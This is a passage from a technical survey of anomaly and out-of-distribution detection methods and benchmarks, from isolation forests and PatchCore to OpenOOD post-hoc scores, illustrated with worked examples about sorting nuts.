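One way to test anomaly detection is to treat each CIFAR-10 class as normal in turn, so a dog is normal in one round and an anomaly in the other nine. Ahmed and Courville discourage this method because people who need a one-class detector are usually looking for subtle variations of one object, such as a damaged part, and not for a completely different object.

The recipe does match some uses. Yang and colleagues mention in their survey programs that collect images of a single category from the web and need to discard everything else. A program collecting images of cats, for example, should treat a dog as an anomaly.

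Holding out one class avoids the odd mix of the one-class test, but a detector could still flag the held-out class by its background. In ImageNet, for example, most photographs of race cars show a race track, and ringneck snakes are often shown in people's hands. Ahmed and Courville therefore hold out each class in turn and average the results. This makes it less likely that one background decides the score, though a detector that uses backgrounds may still gain from several of them. They also suggest harder tests within narrow groups, such as six kinds of spider or twelve breeds of hound.

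Researchers build anomaly tests from class labels partly because real anomalies are scarce and the data on them often belongs to companies that don't publish it. Dietterich and colleagues started with 19 public datasets and labeled one or more classes in each as anomalies. They then varied how common the anomalies were, how hard each one was to detect, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant measurements the data contained, producing 11,888 benchmark datasets. The anomalies are still artificial, but the variations let researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately, which a single collection of real defects doesn't allow.

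### What an average over many datasets can hide

A large collection of datasets doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Röchner and colleagues wrote a simple detector that scores an item by the share of its measurements below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. They compared it with four established or recent methods on ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets, using only normal data for training. The simple detector had the second-best average rank by AUROC, and its difference from the other four was not statistically significant.

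It also misses anomalies whose coordinates are all average. If the normal points form a ring around the origin, for example, an anomaly at the centre gets a score of 0. This failure barely changes the method's average rank over many datasets as long as few of them contain such anomalies.

Random splits cause another problem when anomalies are rare. One dataset in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* has 30 anomalies among 95,156 items. If only two of the 30 were of a particular type, splitting the data into five parts would leave at least three parts with no example of that type.

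Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications into scenarios that share the same kind of anomaly, data and priorities, and comparing detectors only within a scenario. Detectors would be rewarded for precision in a fraud scenario, and for finding many different errors rather than the same one repeatedly in a scenario for checking a medical database. They consider the objection that this would split the field into small niches and let authors pick the objective on which their own method wins. They respond that researchers should agree on the objective for each scenario before comparing methods. That would help, but researchers have not yet reached such an agreement.

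### Tuning and repeated splits

Most detectors have settings that are much easier to choose with examples of the inputs they are meant to detect. Ahmed and Courville criticise ODIN, an early OOD detector, because its users have to choose two settings separately for each OOD dataset. In real use, nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will arrive. Dietterich gives a similar warning about one set of results, for which a student had tuned a setting on labelled test data.

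Zhang and colleagues provide separate OOD images for tuning. The tuning images for CIFAR-10 come from 20 held-out classes of TinyImageNet, and those for ImageNet-1K come from a held-out part of OpenImage-O. This keeps the test images out of the tuning. But TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images in the same benchmarks, so tuning can still favour a detector that picks up on how those datasets were collected.

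Detectors can also be tuned without real OOD images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reviews earlier substitutes, including images of random noise and in-distribution images with small adversarial changes, and notes that researchers had never compared these approaches systematically. The substitutes have their own settings, such as the size of the adversarial change, so using them still requires some choices.

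Anomaly tests can also depend on labels when the alarm threshold is set. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates the training data but sets each threshold on clean, labelled validation data and keeps it fixed for the test. It chooses the threshold to get a high F1-score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught. Using clean validation data isolates the effect of contamination on the detector's scores. However, a plant whose records contain unnoticed attacks might have no clean, labelled data for setting the threshold. A threshold chosen by F1-score also depends on how common attacks are in the validation data.

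A single split can distort results, so *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to OOD detection. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test. In OOD detection with outlier exposure, this would put images of the same OOD class in both training and testing, so the class would no longer be unknown. The paper's dual version spreads every ID class evenly over the parts but keeps each OOD class within a single part. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and five parts, a detector could train with 80 of the OOD classes and be tested on the other 20.

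The method also accounts for subclasses. If "dog" is an ID class, the training data should include every breed, or the detector may flag an unfamiliar breed that the classifier ought to accept. The OOD classes should include close relatives of the ID classes, since a test with only birds would be too easy for a detector trained on dogs.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked dual cross-validation by finding which detectors differed significantly in a reference experiment, then measuring how well the procedure reproduced those findings. The best agreement was 9.86 out of 10. This supports using dual cross-validation to compare detectors on a given pair of datasets, but ten of their eleven pairs consist of two whole datasets, so Dietterich's objection still applies to those ten.

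## Anomaly detection methods and what their benchmarks show

Most anomaly detectors receive no class labels, so they can't score an input by a classifier's uncertainty. Instead, they might measure how far the input lies from its neighbours or how poorly a model reconstructs it. Each measure works only if anomalies differ from normal data in that respect.

### Random cuts

An isolation forest scores a point by how easily random cuts separate it from the other points. The algorithm picks one measurement at random, picks a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values, and divides the data there. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone. A point's depth is the number of cuts needed to isolate it, and the algorithm averages this depth over many random trees. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) contrasts this approach with most earlier methods, which build a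 profile of normal data and then look for points that don't fit it.

Suppose four nuts have tints of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 10, and with probability 0.8 it falls between 2 and 10, which isolates the last nut at once. If it falls between 0 and 1, that nut needs 1.11 more cuts on average, and if it falls between 1 and 2, it needs one more. The average depth is therefore

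1 + 0.1 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.21.

The score is 2^(−d/r), where d is the point's average depth and r is the expected depth in a random tree of that size, here 2.17.

| Tint | Average depth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.68 |

An anomaly can be harder to detect when others resemble it. If a fifth nut has a tint of 9, the first cut usually leaves the two discoloured nuts together, and the score of the nut with a tint of 10 falls to 0.57. Building each tree from a small random sample reduces this problem, because the sample often contains only one of the similar anomalies.

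### Distances to neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to the closest training point, or the average distance to the k closest. It needs no model of the data, but a given distance counts as equally anomalous whether the surrounding training data are dense or sparse.

Suppose one supplier's nuts have tints of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another's have tints of 5, 6, 7 and 8. A new nut with a tint of 0.8 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, while each of the second supplier's nuts is 1 from its nearest neighbour. By this measure the new nut looks less suspicious than any of the second supplier's nuts, although it lies far outside the first supplier's narrow range.

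The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a point's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. In Dietterich's simplified version, which uses one neighbour, the new nut scores 0.5/0.1 = 5, while each of the second supplier's nuts scores 1/1 = 1. But if a machine makes nuts with almost identical tints, a harmless difference can produce a very high score.

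### Boundaries around the data

One-class methods learn a boundary around most of the training data. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that holds them, while letting a few points fall outside at a cost. It chooses a centre a and radius R to minimize

R² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here φ turns each input into a list of features, ξᵢ measures how far training point i lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for points outside it. The anomaly score is ‖φ(x) − a‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere. If tint is the only feature, the sphere is an interval. For a large sample of sound nuts, with C set to leave out 5% of them, the interval again runs from about −1.96 to 1.96.

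The one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead looks for a flat surface in the feature space that separates most of the data from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. Both methods usually define their features through a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The resulting score resembles a density estimate based on a subset of the training points. The user has to choose the kernel's width, with little evidence to guide the choice if there are no labelled anomalies. A narrow kernel can produce a separate boundary around each training point, while a wide one can treat the gap between two separate groups as normal.

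Deep SVDD learns the features as well. It trains a neural network to place normal inputs close to a fixed centre and uses the distance from that centre as the score. The network could do this by sending every input, including anomalies, to the centre, so designers restrict it, for example by leaving out the constants that each layer normally adds.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the anomaly score of an input x is ‖x − D(E(x))‖. The method assumes that a model trained on normal data will rebuild anomalies badly.

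Suppose the factory records the width and weight of each nut as standard deviations from the mean, and the two rise together. A simple autoencoder might keep only the average of the two numbers. It would encode a nut at (3, 3) as 3 and reconstruct it as (3, 3), with no error. It would encode a nut at (1, −1) as 0 and reconstruct it as (0, 0), with an error of 1.41. The large nut is much rarer, but the second nut, which is too light for its width, has the higher error. Reconstruction error therefore isn't a measure of rarity, although people often treat both as measures of how abnormal an input is.

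Dietterich describes an early use of reconstruction error in NavLab, a self-driving van from 1992. Its network predicted the steering angle and also reconstructed the camera image, and a poor reconstruction was a sign that the predicted angle might be wrong. Researchers would now call this OOD detection, because the error was used to check another prediction. A system for the ChemCam instrument on NASA's Mars rover used reconstruction error for exploration. It fitted a linear model only to rock spectra that a user had marked as uninteresting, then showed the user the spectrum with the highest error.

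### PatchCore

A thin scratch changes only a few pixels, so a detector that compares whole photographs can easily miss it. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares small patches instead. It works in four steps.

1. A neural network already trained on ImageNet turns each patch of a normal photograph into a list of features. PatchCore takes them from the network's middle layers, because the final layers are too specialized in ImageNet's classes, and averages them with those of adjacent patches.
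2. PatchCore stores the features of all the normal patches in a memory bank.
3. To save space, it keeps a subset that covers the whole bank. It builds this subset by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen.
4. For a new photograph, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest distance, after an adjustment for how rare the matching stored patch is, becomes the image's score. The individual distances form a map of where the defect is.

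*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical sizes of 784 patches per photograph and around 200,000 lists of features from 200 to 300 training photographs, before the reduction. Its version averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so the score depends less on any single patch.

Taking the largest patch distance rather than the average makes small defects easier to detect. If 783 patches have a distance of 1 and one scratched patch has a distance of 6, the average is only 1.006, but the maximum is 6.

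Roth and colleagues describe defect detection as an out-of-distribution problem, in which a model has to recognise samples from outside the training distribution. A scratch on a metal nut fits this description because no patch of an undamaged nut looks like it, but an undamaged nut photographed under a new lamp can also fit.

### Comparisons on tables of measurements

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), Emmott, Das and colleagues call the common premise of these methods the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. Detectors look for statistical outliers, and users hope that these are the anomalies they want. To see how well this works, the team derived thousands of tests from the 19 public datasets described in the previous section and ran eight algorithms on each.

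Dietterich's 2021 summary of the project covers 11,888 tests. Nearest neighbours and isolation forest did best, and the kernel versions of one-class SVM and SVDD did worst. The earlier paper covers 25,685 tests and a slightly different set of algorithms, without plain nearest neighbours. Emmott and colleagues calculated its averages on a transformed scale. Converted back to AUROC, those averages include the following.

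| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.75 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.72 |
| One-class SVM | 0.64 |
| SVDD | 0.54 |

Even these modest figures leave out the hardest tests, because Emmott and colleagues excluded any test on which no algorithm clearly beat a random ranking. This removed 41% of tests from the AUROC results. Performance also fell when anomalies resembled normal points, clustered together or made up a larger share of the data, and when the data included irrelevant measurements. These could outnumber the original measurements. Doubling the average distance between points takes about four times as many measurements, so a dataset with ten would gain about 30 irrelevant ones.

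*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, including ten made by using pretrained networks to extract features from images and text. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than the others. The earlier ranking could still be right, because 57 datasets may be too few to detect small differences. But the thousands of earlier tests came from only 19 source datasets, so they provide weaker evidence about new kinds of data than the same number of independent tests would.

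Han and colleagues also generated four kinds of artificial anomaly, starting from a model of the normal data in each dataset.

- Local anomalies have the same centres as the normal groups but five times the covariance, so they spread out around them.
- Global anomalies are spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the data.
- Dependency anomalies have realistic values for each measurement but lack the usual relations between them, like the nut that was too light for its width.
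- Clustered anomalies form groups of their own, away from the normal data.

On some of these, the best unsupervised method did better than methods that had learned from labelled anomalies. Labels helped more on the original datasets, where most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with only 1% of the anomalies labelled. That advantage depends on future anomalies resembling the labelled ones, and Han and colleagues warn that supervised detectors may miss unknown types.

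A later paper, *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), introduces a detector called WAND and compares it with 16 others on 47 of the ADBench datasets. The table shows some of the results, with ranks from 1 (best) to 17.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| WAND | 0.777 | 5.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 6.04 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.729 | 7.54 |
| One-class SVM | 0.730 | 8.80 |
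| Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 10.11 |

Isolation forest is again near the top, but nearest neighbours is only in the middle, and one-class SVM is no longer far behind. WAND came first on only about seven of the 47 datasets, counting ties as fractions, while kernel density estimation came first on six despite a mean rank of 8.69. The overall winner therefore may not suit a particular dataset. Röchner and colleagues' simple percentile detector also did well, which suggests that recent methods have gained little on these tables.

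### Photographs of products

Results on industrial photographs improved much more. Researchers usually test on MVTec AD and on VisA, which has 12 categories and 10,821 images, 1,200 of them with defects. PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD in 2021, with a separate memory bank for each category.

INP-Former, published in 2025, uses a single model for all categories. It extracts a few prototypes of normal appearance from the photograph being inspected and uses them to reconstruct the photograph's features. *Reproducing INP-Former* reports that the retrained model scored 99.67% on MVTec AD and 98.90% on VisA, nearly the same as the original results. Miyai and colleagues noted that detectors had already reached about 99% on the one-class semantic tests.

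A method can achieve these scores and still miss defects. The reproduction set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the normal MVTec AD test photographs. Only 63.6% of the 250 photographs with the smallest defects scored above it. This count pools all the categories, while the benchmark calculates AUROC within each one, so part of the gap may come from categories whose scores are generally higher or lower than others. A factory that wants one threshold for all its products would have the same problem.

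INP-Former's scores tended to rise with the size of the defect on both datasets. The researchers had expected large defects to be harder to detect, because the method assumes that most of a defective photograph is still normal.

### Harder industrial benchmarks

By 2025, the best methods often differed by less than one percentage point of AU-PRO on the older datasets. In response, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 8,000 photographs in eight new categories. They include transparent and overlapping objects, normal products that vary greatly, and extremely small defects. Every method tested averaged below 60% AU-PRO. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data private and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to those answers.

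With its default settings, INP-Former scored an image-level AUROC of 63.4% on the public part of MVTec AD 2, compared with 99.67% on MVTec AD. For wall plugs it scored 46.1%, slightly worse than chance. Using one prototype per photograph instead of the default six raised the overall AUROC to 65.8%, although one prototype had given the worst results on the older datasets.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results here for marking defective pixels. The table gives scores on the private test data, first under the training lighting and then under a mix of familiar and new lighting. The AU-PRO figures cover false positive rates up to 5%, and the F1 figures are pixel-level.

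| Method | AU-PRO, same / mixed lighting | F1, same / mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 41.9 / 35.8 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | 40.0 / 25.3 | 15.4 / 8.0 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 37.1 / 34.0 | not reported |
| ISVL, best in the 2025 challenge | not reported | 53.8 / 51.4 |
| SuperADD | not reported | 57.4 / 54.4 |

Image sizes and training settings differ between methods, so small gaps in their scores mean little. PatchCore's AU-PRO was only 28.8 with smaller images under the same lighting as in training.

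PatchCore has the highest AU-PRO of the three methods scored on it, yet its F1 is close to zero. As with rare frauds, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If one pixel in a thousand is defective, wrongly flagging 5% of normal pixels limits F1 to about 4%, even when the detector finds every defective pixel. Such a result still adds to AU-PRO, which averages over many thresholds, while F1 depends on the one threshold the system uses.

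Like PatchCore, SuperADD stores features of normal patches and measures distances to them, but it uses DINOv3, a much newer image model, and examines each photograph in overlapping sections. Roming and colleagues randomly brighten or darken the training photographs by up to 20% before storing their features. This approximates the factory's rule that a new lamp is not a defect, and the detector's F1 falls by only three points under mixed lighting. They set the alarm threshold using normal photographs held out from the memory bank.

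The averages combine very different scores for individual products. Under the same lighting as in training, SuperADD reached an F1 of 88.5% for fabric but 11.6% for cans, and under mixed lighting its score for cans fell to 0.4%. Some defects in the public photographs of cans are barely visible to people.

Other benchmarks test whether one detector can cover many products. *Real-IAD* (2024) has 30 categories and more than 150,000 images, taken from several angles because some defects are invisible from a single viewpoint. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended this to 160 categories and 198,950 images in *Real-IAD Variety*. They damaged the products deliberately because production lines yield too few natural defects for such a collection.

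Dinomaly, a reconstruction method, scored an image-level AUROC of 91.4% when trained on 30 of these categories together, but 85.4% with all 160. An improved version reached 87.1%, the best result among the methods trained this way. SimpleNet, which learns to separate normal features from artificially altered ones, fell from 75.4% to 53.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model covering many products learns overly general features, and that a reconstruction model may become flexible enough to rebuild the defects too. MambaAD, however, fell from 87.4% with 30 categories to 72.5% with 100, then rose to 81.7% with all 160.

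With 160 categories, SimpleNet's AUPR was 88.5%, roughly what a random ranking would score, because about 89% of the test photographs show defective products. Its AUROC was 53.7%. Wang and colleagues left PatchCore out because a memory bank for 160 categories would need too much memory.

### Defects described in words

Vision-language models can look for defects without any photographs of the product. WinCLIP gives CLIP two kinds of description, such as "a flawless metal nut" and "a damaged metal nut", and checks which one matches the photograph better. Suppose the similarity is 0.22 for the first description and 0.24 for the second. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so the probability of damage is

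e²⁴ / (e²² + e²⁴) = 0.88.

To locate the damage, WinCLIP repeats the comparison on small windows of the photograph.

AnomalyCLIP learns its descriptions of "normal" and "abnormal" instead of relying on a person to write them. It trains on labelled defects in other products, and the descriptions it learns don't mention a particular object, so it can inspect products that weren't in its training data. Researchers call this zero-shot detection, even though the system has trained on defects.

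AnomalyCLIP scored an AUROC of 68.6% on a 30-category subset of Real-IAD Variety and 69.3% on all 160 categories. Its score barely changes as products are added because it isn't trained on them, but on the subset it scores much lower than the best methods that are. AdaptCLIP, a later system, scored 72.9% with no photographs of the product and 88.1% with four photographs of normal examples.

That is slightly above the improved Dinomaly's 87.1%, although Dinomaly was trained on about 125 normal photographs per category. AdaptCLIP had other advantages, however. It was also trained on other defect datasets, and it receives four photographs of the product under inspection, while Dinomaly has to handle all 160 products without a label identifying the one in the image. Still, the gain of 15 points from four photographs suggests that much of what the detector lacked was information about how a defect-free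 product looks.

Results with a single normal photograph vary widely by product. *DriftAD* (2026) reports that on MVTec AD, WinCLIP scored 99.8% for carpet and 98.2% for bottles but only 72.3% for capsules, where PatchCore scored 67.8%. The DriftAD method, which adjusts its text descriptions to fit the photographs, scored 92.5% for capsules.

### What each score assumes

None of these methods needs class labels, but each makes an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal data.

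| Method | Anomalies should | Example it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | be few and easy to cut off along single measurements | a nut with an ordinary width and weight in the wrong combination |
| Nearest neighbours | be farther from normal points than those are from one another | a slight departure from a very uniform group |
| Local outlier factor | lie in sparser places than their neighbours | a dense group of identical faults in the training data |
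| One-class SVM and SVDD | fall outside a boundary of the chosen smoothness | a fault in a gap between two normal groups |
| Deep SVDD | stay away from the centre of the learned features | a fault in a detail that the network ignores |
| Autoencoder | be hard to rebuild | an oversized nut with normal proportions |
| PatchCore | contain at least one unfamiliar patch | a familiar part in the wrong place |
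| WinCLIP | match a description of damage | an intact nut of the wrong size |

MVTec built a separate dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, to test for the weakness in the PatchCore row. Besides scratches and dents, it contains logical anomalies, such as a permitted object in an invalid place or a missing required object. PatchCore compares each patch with the whole memory bank, regardless of where in the image the stored patches came from. This helps when products are not perfectly aligned, but it also lets a correct part in the wrong position match the bank. Roming and colleagues observed a similar weakness in SuperADD, which often fails to detect missing pieces of wall plugs or an empty vial.

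The methods also differ in how much they depend on clean training data. ADBench and Emmott and colleagues both allow unlabelled anomalies among the data, while PatchCore assumes that every stored photograph is normal. If its training set includes one scratched nut, similar scratches may later be scored as normal because they closely match the stored one. Reducing the memory bank doesn't reliably remove the scratch, because the procedure tends to keep patches that are far from the others. Averaging over nine neighbours weakens the effect of a single bad patch, but not of many similar ones.

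All the methods depend on the choice of features. Emmott and colleagues note that, without labels, users can specify the task only through this choice. The nearest-neighbour principle gives a mean AUROC of 0.73 on the ADBench tables but up to 0.996 on MVTec AD, where a pretrained network supplies features that make many defects stand out. These datasets are too different to compare directly, but when both methods are tested on the same photographs, SuperADD outperforms PatchCore with better features and several other changes.

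A model with good features still has to learn what is normal for a particular product. *Reproducing INP-Former* took a model trained on Real-IAD and applied it unchanged to VisA, where it scored an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance. Training about 5% of its parameters, using only normal photographs from VisA, raised the score to 94.4%.

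## Out-of-distribution detection methods and what their benchmarks show

Most OOD detectors compute a score from the outputs or internal features of a classifier already trained on class labels. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they leave the classifier's training unchanged. Many of these scores need class outputs or ordinary data grouped by class, which most anomaly detectors lack because they are trained without class labels.

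### A sorter with three sizes

A neural-network classifier first turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose the factory's size sorter uses three features.

- u measures apparent size. It averages −3 for small nuts, 0 for medium ones and 3 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class.
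- v measures what all nuts have in common, such as a hexagonal outline. It averages 8 in every class, with a standard deviation of 1.
- w measures whether the thread in the hole is missing. It averages 0 in every class, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The last layer computes

z_small = v − 3u − 4.5, z_medium = v, z_large = v + 3u − 4.5.

It gives w no weight, because all the training nuts had a thread and w did not help tell the sizes apart. The table shows five photographs and four of the scores explained below.

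| Photograph | u, v, w | Logits (small, medium, large) | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy | Mahalanobis distance, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium nut | 0, 8, 0 | 3.5, 8, 3.5 | 0.98 | 8 | −8.02 | 0 |
| Nut between medium and large | 1.5, 8, 0 | −1, 8, 8 | 0.50 | 8 | −8.69 | 2.25 |
| Extra-large nut | 6.5, 8, 0 | −16, 8, 23 | 1.00 | 23 | −23.00 | 12.25 |
| Glove | 0, 3, 0 | −1.5, 3, −1.5 | 0.98 | 3 | −3.02 | 25 |
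| Washer | 0, 8, 1 | 3.5, 8, 3.5 | 0.98 | 8 | −8.02 | 100 |

The sorter should accept the medium nut and the nut between two sizes. It should reject the glove, the washer and the extra-large nut, which is a fourth size. An item is suspicious if the probability or the highest logit is low, or if the energy or the distance is high.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

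p_k = e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags an input when the highest of these probabilities is low. Of the five photographs, it flags only the nut between two sizes, an ordinary nut. The glove gets the same 0.98 as the medium nut because its three logits are all lower by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. MSP can miss an unfamiliar object because the classifier may still assign one class a high probability.

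ODIN, also from 2017, changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax function, and it moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises the highest probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ p_k(x; T)).

The method relies on this step raising the probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. The temperature alone helps with the nut between two sizes. At T = 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the highest logit and the average logit. That gap is 3 for both this nut and the medium one, so both score 0.3343. The glove has the same gap, so it still passes.

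The maximum logit score skips the softmax function and uses the highest logit itself. The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ e^(z_k).

Both scores distinguish the glove from the nuts, because they keep the overall level of the logits. Neither can detect the washer, since w doesn't affect any logit. Both also miss the extra-large nut, which has a higher top logit than any typical nut because z_large keeps growing as u increases.

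Activation clipping, or ReAct, addresses inputs that get high logits from a few extreme features. It replaces each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where c is a high percentile of the features of ID images, and then usually computes the energy. Suppose v is the sum of four features, each about 2 for a nut. A strip of shiny foil might have features of 9, 0, 0 and 0, which would give it a v of 9, higher than a typical nut's 8. With c = 3, the nut's total stays at 8, but the foil's falls to 3, the same as the glove's.

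### Scores from the classifier's features

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, use a version with one mean μ_c per class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes:

d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), S(x) = min over c of d_c(x).

In the example, this means dividing the squared differences in u and v by 1 and the squared difference in w by 0.01. The washer differs from every nut by ten standard deviations in w, so its squared distance is 100.

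The detector needs the size labels to flag the extra-large nut. Without them, a detector using the same features would treat all nuts as one group centred on u = 0. If the three sizes are equally common, the variance of u in that group is 7, made up of 1 within the sizes and 6 between them. The extra-large nut's squared distance then falls from 12.25 to 6.5²/7, or about 6.0. This is below the threshold that accepts 95% of nuts, which is a little above 7 with or without labels.

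The nearest-neighbour score works as it does in anomaly detection, but it uses the classifier's features, usually after scaling each feature vector to length 1. The size labels affect the score only through these features, which the network learned from them. PatchCore's features also come from a network trained with class labels, but those labels describe the objects in ImageNet, not the products being inspected.

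ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, which are u and v for the sorter, and measures the length r of the part of a new input's features that lies outside them. It then treats αr as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and uses that class's softmax probability as the score. The constant α scales r so that the extra logit and the highest ordinary logit have the same average over the training data. For the sorter, the highest ordinary logit averages about 11 and r averages 0.08, so α is about 140. The washer has an r of 1, so its extra logit is about 140, while its logit for "medium" is 8.

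| Method | What it takes from the class labels |
|---|---|
| MSP and ODIN | differences between the class logits |
| Maximum logit and energy | the class logits, including their overall level |
| ReAct | the class logits, after clipping the features |
| Mahalanobis distance | a mean for each class and the spread within classes |
| Nearest neighbours | only the features that the network learned from labels |
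| ViM | the class logits, plus a residual that needs no labels |

### What OpenOOD found

Until 2022, researchers tested these scores on different datasets with different classifiers. *OpenOOD* put 35 methods into one code base with nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection, and stated that detection should not harm the classification of ID inputs. Its best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 was an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 90.5% for nearest neighbours and 86.9% for MSP. That result came from PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures and was not designed for OOD detection. Methods that needed special training generally did no better than post-hoc scores. Each method ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

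A year later, Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5, with about 40 methods and three training runs for most results outside ImageNet-1K. Its standard benchmarks use these datasets:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

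The CIFAR benchmarks divide OOD datasets into near and far by image content, but Zhang and colleagues divided the ImageNet ones by how well detectors did on each. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly by definition.

The next table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. It includes ASH, which removes most of the features in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

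| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
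| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 92.7 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these nine on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours scores highest on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images but lower than MSP on ImageNet-1K's. Later methods improved on MSP by up to ten points on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, but by only about two on its near-OOD sets.

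Post-hoc scores leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, at 76.2% on ImageNet-1K. Most special training methods lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but CSI cut it from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. Data augmentation could improve both accuracy and detection. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of clean and altered images, raised ImageNet-1K accuracy to 77.6% and ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best of any combination tested.

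Version 1.5 also has a harder test, full-spectrum detection, which adds ID images with changes such as blur, noise and unusual styles. These correspond to the nuts under the new lamp, so the detector should accept them. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than ten points. But the classifier's accuracy on this broader ID set was only 54.4%, so it may have misclassified many of the images that a detector wrongly rejected. Rejecting those images could be useful in practice.

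Output-based scores can also be applied to models other than image classifiers, as long as the models' output has a similar form. Zhang and colleagues expect document classifiers to need few changes, but they got poor results when they tested the scores on age estimation. The network they used estimates a person's age by weighting every age from 0 to 100, and they tested whether its outputs could separate faces from other photographs. Energy had an AUROC of 45.3% on textures and 63.7% on places, while maximum logit had 59.6% and 41.5%, so each score did worse than chance (50%) on one of the two sets.

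### How training changes the ranking

OpenOOD's main ImageNet results come from a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained with one standard recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the same network and training images but varied the recipe. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 trained models, which differed in data augmentation, training schedule, self-supervised pretraining and adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the classifier). They used eight OOD sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and clothing images) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor).

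Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to detect OOD inputs better only among models below the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Many researchers had assumed that this relationship held generally. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy is of little use for predicting detection in that range, though a correlation this weak hardly shows that accuracy harms detection in general. The correlation fell much more steeply for some detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, which rescales features before computing the energy.

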